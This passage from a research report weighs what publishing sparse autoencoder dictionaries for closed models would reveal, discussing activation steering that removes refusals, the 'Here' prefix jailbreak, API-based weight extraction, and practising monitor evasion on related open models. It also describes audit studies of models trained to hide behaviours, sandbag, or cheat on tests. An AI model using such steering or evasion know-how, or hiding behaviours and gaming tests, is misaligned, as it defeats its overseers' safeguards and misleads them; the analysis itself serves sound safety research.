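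Makers of closed models have trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for their own use. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) compares its SAEs with those for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4, which had up to 34 million and 16 million features respectively. It lists the ratio of features to activation length as 8 and 32 for the Llama SAEs and as "proprietary" for the closed models. The companies had good reason to be careful about this ratio if they wanted to hide the size of their models, because dividing the number of features by the ratio gives the activation length. For example, a Llama Scope SAE with 32,768 features and a ratio of 8 must have activations of 32,768 / 8 = 4,096 numbers.

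How much more a dictionary would give an outsider depends on the access that person already has.

| Access | See activations | Add a direction | Fine-tune | Train an SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A service that allows steering | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes | Only with activations |
| A service that allows fine-tuning | No | No | Yes, under the maker's rules | No |
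| Prompts only | No | No | No | No |

### Someone who can only send prompts

An ordinary customer of a closed model cannot add a scaled direction αd to its activations, so they cannot use a published direction to steer it. The direction might still be useful as a target for prompts if some prompt could produce the same activations as steering. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under certain assumptions, no prompt can do this exactly.

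Suppose an activation is a single number and a model accepts only three prompts, which produce 1.0, 2.0 and 3.5. Steering by adding 0.7 gives 1.7, 2.7 and 4.2, which no prompt produces. Steering would produce another prompt's value only if it added or subtracted exactly 1.0, 1.5 or 2.5, and a number drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being one of those. Real activations have thousands of numbers and real models accept an enormous range of prompts, but the activations those prompts produce are still separate points in a continuous space.

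A real steering vector isn't random, because people usually compute it from the model's own activations. To deal with this, Mishra and colleagues write the mismatch between a steered prompt s and an unsteered prompt s′ as

g = ‖F(s′) − (F(s) + v)‖²

where F gives the activation and v is the steering vector. If the two states match, g is zero. Both F and v depend on the model's weights in a very smooth way (mathematicians call such functions real-analytic). If a function of this kind is above zero for even one choice of weights, it can equal zero only on a set of weights that has zero probability. The researchers therefore had to construct just one suitable choice of weights for each case. Earlier work by Nikolaou and co-authors let them extend the result from randomly initialised models to trained ones.

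The proof covers random directions and the ordinary vectors made by subtracting one average activation from another. It also covers a vector chosen to force a match at one token, but that match almost surely breaks at the next token. An SAE's decoder direction doesn't exactly fit any of these descriptions, though an exact match seems just as unlikely for it.

The result is limited to exact matches. Adding even a millionth of a steering vector would put the model in a state that no prompt can reach, yet the model would almost certainly write the same words as before. So the proof doesn't rule out a prompt that comes close enough to the steered state to produce the same behaviour. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. Their proof also doesn't cover quantised models, which store numbers with so little precision that different states might coincide.

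Their experiments indicate how far apart the states are. They steered three models of about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters either away from refusing or towards an "evil" persona, using ten prompts for each. They then tried every token in the vocabulary at the first position to find one that produced the steered activation. This method recovers the whole original prompt from unsteered activations, one token at a time, but it failed at the first token for every model and prompt when the activations were steered. When the researchers instead took the nearest token at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it as usual.

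That search assumed the new prompt had the same length as the old one. To relax that assumption, the researchers placed up to 64 harmful requests with compliant answers before the real request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama 3.2 1B complied more often, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. This result matters more for safety than the proof does, because an attacker wants a harmful answer, and a prompt can produce one without reproducing the steered state.

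The researchers made the same point with an attack that forces the model's answer to begin with "Here". The next table shows each attack's success rate on 572 harmful requests.

| Model | No attack | "Here" | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3 8B with extra safety training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

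The researchers detected refusals by stock phrases, so the percentages probably include some useless text. The last row is still informative because steering worked on most requests even after extra training had prepared the model for disturbances to its activations. That training stopped the "Here" attack completely. A published refusal direction for such a model would therefore help someone who could inject it, but not someone who could only try "Here".

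The dictionary's labels and example texts show which subjects and styles the model distinguishes, and some of these might still suggest wordings for a customer to try. But the customer cannot check whether a wording activates the intended feature, because the encoder needs the model's activations as input and the customer cannot see them. For the same reason, an attacker who wants to get past a monitor built from published features cannot test attempts in private, as they could with an open model. They must send every attempt to the service, where the maker can see it.

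### Services that allow steering or fine-tuning

A company could let customers steer a closed model, as Goodfire did with the open model Llama. If the service also returned activations, customers could compute an ordinary steering vector from a modest number of prompts, and the comparisons on open models would apply fairly well. If it accepted vectors but returned only text, a dictionary would supply directions that customers could not easily compute themselves. The open record is most likely to understate the danger in this case.

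Even then, an attacker could skip the dictionary and build an attack from random directions, as Korznikov's team did, so a company that accepts any vector has already taken a large risk.

A more cautious company might offer a list of approved features that leaves out the ones involved in refusing. Publishing the decoder could defeat this. A dictionary has many more features than an activation has numbers, so people can usually build a missing direction from the others. In the toy dictionary at the start of this report, feature 4 has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), which is 0.6 times feature 1 plus 0.8 times feature 2. A customer denied feature 4 could turn up features 1 and 2 in those proportions and get the same effect. Without the decoder, the customer wouldn't know the proportions. The company could respond by checking the sum of each customer's changes against the directions it wants to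 block, or by limiting how many features a customer can change at once.

Fine-tuning services usually accept example conversations and return a changed model without giving the customer access to its internals. A customer could not use a feature loss like the Qwen team's, because it depends on activations during training. The team's method for writing training data would work only in part, because the customer could write requests to match a feature's description but couldn't discard the ones that failed to activate the feature.

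An attacker could also use plain fine-tuning instead of the dictionary, since fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards of closed models as well as open ones. The maker of a closed model can screen the training examples and test the finished model, so an attacker might want examples that look harmless but still weaken refusals. Feature labels could conceivably help the attacker choose them, but no experiment on the published suites tested this.

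### Someone with some or all of the weights

A thief who has copied all of a closed model's weights is in the same position as someone who has downloaded an open model, so the open record carries over almost completely. The dictionary would mainly save the thief the expense of training one. McDougall and colleagues describe dictionaries as expensive to train compared with steering vectors.

Outsiders can also recover a small part of a closed model through its API. The best-known demonstration is by Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They used the model's last step, which multiplies the final activation by a matrix W to give every token a score:

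scores = W × final activation

If a model's final activation has two numbers, a and b, and its vocabulary has three tokens with scores a, b and a + b, then the third score is the sum of the other two for every prompt. Someone who collects enough scores will notice that they vary in only two independent ways, and can conclude that the activation has two numbers. The same reasoning works for real models, which have thousands of numbers in an activation and tens of thousands of tokens.

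The services didn't reveal all the scores, and some showed only the five most likely tokens. But these let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose, so the researchers could push a few tokens at a time into the top five and read their scores. For less than $20, they recovered all of W for two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. They also found the exact activation length of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish. They estimated that recovering that model's W would cost under $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for another. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

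A published SAE dictionary would reveal the length of the model's activations for free. It would also undo one of the defences that Carlini and colleagues propose, in which a maker adds fake dimensions to the last step so that the model looks wider than it is. They made the smallest GPT-2 model appear to have activations of 1,024 numbers instead of 768, but an unaltered SAE file would show the true figure.

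Carlini and colleagues prove that the scores determine W only up to an unknown change of coordinates, because rotating all of a model's internal coordinates together would leave every answer the same. A dictionary contains directions in the real coordinates, so it holds information that no number of prompts could reveal. Someone who can inject a direction needs this information, but it is useless by itself to someone who can only read answers, since it makes no difference to them.

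The maker of a closed model could apply a secret rotation to the dictionary before publishing it. Outsiders could still study which features point in similar directions, because rotation leaves the angles between them unchanged. But the directions would no longer work for steering unless someone discovered the rotation.

Seemingly harmless extras published with a dictionary could reveal more than the dictionary does. Suppose a maker publishes a decoder D for the last layer and a table L showing how much each feature raises or lowers every token's score. Ignoring a normalisation step, L = W × D, where W is the model's unembedding matrix, so anyone could solve for W without sending a prompt. Feature pages often list only the few tokens that a feature affects most, which makes the calculation much harder but perhaps not impossible. Someone could start with a W recovered through the API, which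 differs from the true W by an unknown change of coordinates. With an activation length of 2,048, that change has about 4.2 million entries. If each feature's page gave exact scores for 20 tokens, about 210,000 features could in principle supply enough equations to find them.

Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the last layer, and no obvious way to extend their attack to deeper layers, because the steps in between are not linear. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features approximately match single neurons, so a good transcoder for a closed model would show outsiders part of the design of those deeper layers, which no API attack has reached. The files wouldn't give anyone a working model, but a competitor might learn from them. This suggests that a maker worried about copying should be more cautious about releasing transcoders than SAEs.

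### Closed models with open relatives

Some closed models are closely related to models that anyone can download. A company might fine-tune Llama and sell access to the result, or give away a small model and sell a larger one trained on similar text. If features carry over between related models, outsiders can already guess part of the closed model's dictionary, so publishing the actual dictionary discloses less.

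Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on a base model carry over well to its assistant version. To test the Llama Scope suite, He and colleagues applied SAEs trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to the assistant version's activations on 4,000 chat histories. Apart from those for the last layer, the SAEs showed no significant loss of quality. At one middle layer, replacing the activation with an SAE's reconstruction raised the prediction error by 0.162 in the base model and by 0.090 in the assistant. The researchers caution that predictions in chats may be less sensitive to small errors, so the smaller increase doesn't mean the SAE fits the assistant better.

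McDougall and colleagues built their SAEs for assistant models starting from the SAEs for the base models. They say people can compare the two sets directly, so labels for one set should often fit the other.

If a company fine-tunes Llama into a closed product, a rough dictionary for that product is already public. The company's own SAE would mainly add information about what the fine-tuning changed. That information could be sensitive if the company had trained the model on confidential material or taught it to hide something. Cywiński's team used public SAEs to detect secrets that fine-tuning had put into open models, but they had the fine-tuned models' activations, which the company's customers would not have.

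Mapping features between models of different sizes is harder. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, ran pairs of models on the same text and learned a simple formula for turning one model's activation into the other's:

h_B ≈ h_A P + b

The matrix P and the list b are fixed, so the same formula can translate an SAE or a steering vector. The pairs came from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. An SAE translated from a small model to a larger one worked better than a random SAE but clearly worse than an SAE trained on the larger model. But starting further training from the translated SAE cut the computation needed for a good SAE by 30% to 50%.

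Individual features carried over unevenly. Features for sentence structure, such as one that fires on the last comma in a list, carried over fairly consistently. Features for meaning tended to carry over either well or badly. Steering vectors that changed the language of Gemma's answers worked for some languages but not others after being translated between models. The researchers didn't test refusal, which could carry over well or badly.

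A dictionary translated from a small model to a larger one covers only part of the larger model's space if the small model's activation vectors have fewer dimensions. It will also miss any concepts that only the larger model has learned, and those may be the ones that matter most in a stronger closed model.

An outsider could not learn P for a closed model in this way, because doing so requires activations from both models. But with a published dictionary for the closed model, the outsider might be able to match its features to an open model's by label, such as "legal language" in both, and fit P to the pairs. If the open model's activations have 4,096 numbers, this would require at least 4,096 independent pairs, a small share of a typical dictionary. The outsider could then use P to translate the closed model's alarm features into the open model and practise avoiding them there, in private.

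It is doubtful that this would work. Labels are often vague, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that features from different SAEs in different models are generally not comparable. Chen and colleagues tested only models from the same family that split text into tokens in the same way. But some tools do transfer between models. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes probes (simple detectors that read activations) that were trained on one model and used to monitor another, with some loss of performance. If detectors can be reused this way, attackers may be able to practice against a copy of the detector they will face.

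Attackers can also practise on a model similar to their target without using a sparse autoencoder. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that a jailbreak is more likely to transfer between two models if they represent text in similar ways. Training the practice model on the target's answers to harmless questions made attacks transfer more often. So an attacker who can only send prompts to a closed model already has a way to make a similar model to practise on, and a sparse autoencoder would add much only if it improved on that method.

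### Stronger models and closer supervision

The maker of a leading closed model could not argue, as Goodfire did for Llama, that the model was too weak to be very dangerous. Such a model's answers could do far more damage than an 8-billion-parameter model's, so even a small increase in the probability of misuse from releasing a dictionary would deserve more attention.

On the other hand, most people could misuse a closed model only through the maker's service, where the maker can look for suspicious requests, suspend accounts and filter answers. The maker can also retrain or withdraw the model if the published dictionary turns out to be dangerous.

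Retraining a model might not make its published dictionary useless. SAEs trained on a base model still work after assistant training, which changes the model much more than a quick safety patch does. To be sure the dictionary no longer worked, the developer might have to replace the model with one trained from scratch. The developer also could not recall the published files, so someone who stole the weights a year later could still get the dictionary.

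When users can only send prompts to a closed model, the service's supervision and their inability to inject steering vectors seem to reduce the risk more than the new information increases it, at least if the release is an SAE. The case is weaker if the service accepts steering vectors or the release includes transcoders. This judgement rests on reasoning about access and on indirect experiments.

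### Treating an open model as if it were closed

Researchers could test this directly by taking an open model and hiding its weights from the people attacking it. One team would only be able to prompt the model, while another would also have the suite. Both would have the same time, money and number of requests. Judges who didn't know which team had produced each answer would assess whether the model had refused and whether the answer was correct and useful.

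A limited search found no study that does this. The closest is *AuditBench* (2026), in which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They trained each behaviour in four ways, which made 56 models, and taught the models not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. In some runs the agent had only a chat interface, and in others it had an extra tool, such as readings from Goodfire's SAE.

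| Tools | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and batches of prefilled answers | 51.6% |
| Chat and batches of text written as the user | 53.2% |
| Chat and batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

SAE readings helped little for any of the four kinds of training. The three methods in the table that beat chat use only text, with a helper model writing up to 100 varied prompts at a time. But the user has to start the model's answer or send text outside the usual conversation format, which a chat window doesn't allow and some closed services don't permit.

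In one case, SAE readings did help the agent choose what to ask. One model had a hidden bias against regulating AI, and the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with the SAE. The SAE is a more likely explanation for this increase than luck, because the active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent followed them up with questions about policy. An increase that large would happen by luck less than 1% of the time in a single comparison, though one wouldn't be very surprising among 56 models. Two of the text-only methods found the same bias in 15 of 16 runs.

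In another case, the agent missed a clue in the readings. The model's secret was that it cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the listed tests. Its active features included one for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the agent, and they expect more capable agents to make better use of such tools.

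Human experts have not found SAE readings easy to use either. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team looked for models that deliberately did badly on tests, but skipped SAEs because training them for each model would have taken too long. The researchers later tried Goodfire's SAE on two of the models and remained divided over how much it would have helped. The strength of one promising feature was only weakly related to how much a model was underperforming.

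Compared with a real test on a closed model, these studies favour SAEs in one way and disadvantage them in another. The agent in *AuditBench* could see which features were active in the model it was questioning, and someone with only the published files could not. But a full suite might have shown more than Goodfire's SAE, which covers a single layer. Finding a hidden habit is also a different task from getting past a refusal or a monitor.

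A proper test would need a third team with a fake suite, made by shuffling the labels among the features. If that team did as well as the one with the real suite, the benefit would have come from having a long list of ideas. The test would also need about 350 attempts per team to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 30% with prompts alone to 40% with the suite. *AuditBench* had 896 runs for each tool, so a test of this size is practical with AI agents.

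The hardest part would be keeping the model's identity secret, since a team that recognised Llama could download it. Sheshadri and colleagues told their models to call themselves PRISM-4, but a determined team would still work out which model it had. The researchers could avoid the problem by using a model its maker had not yet released and training the suite for it themselves.
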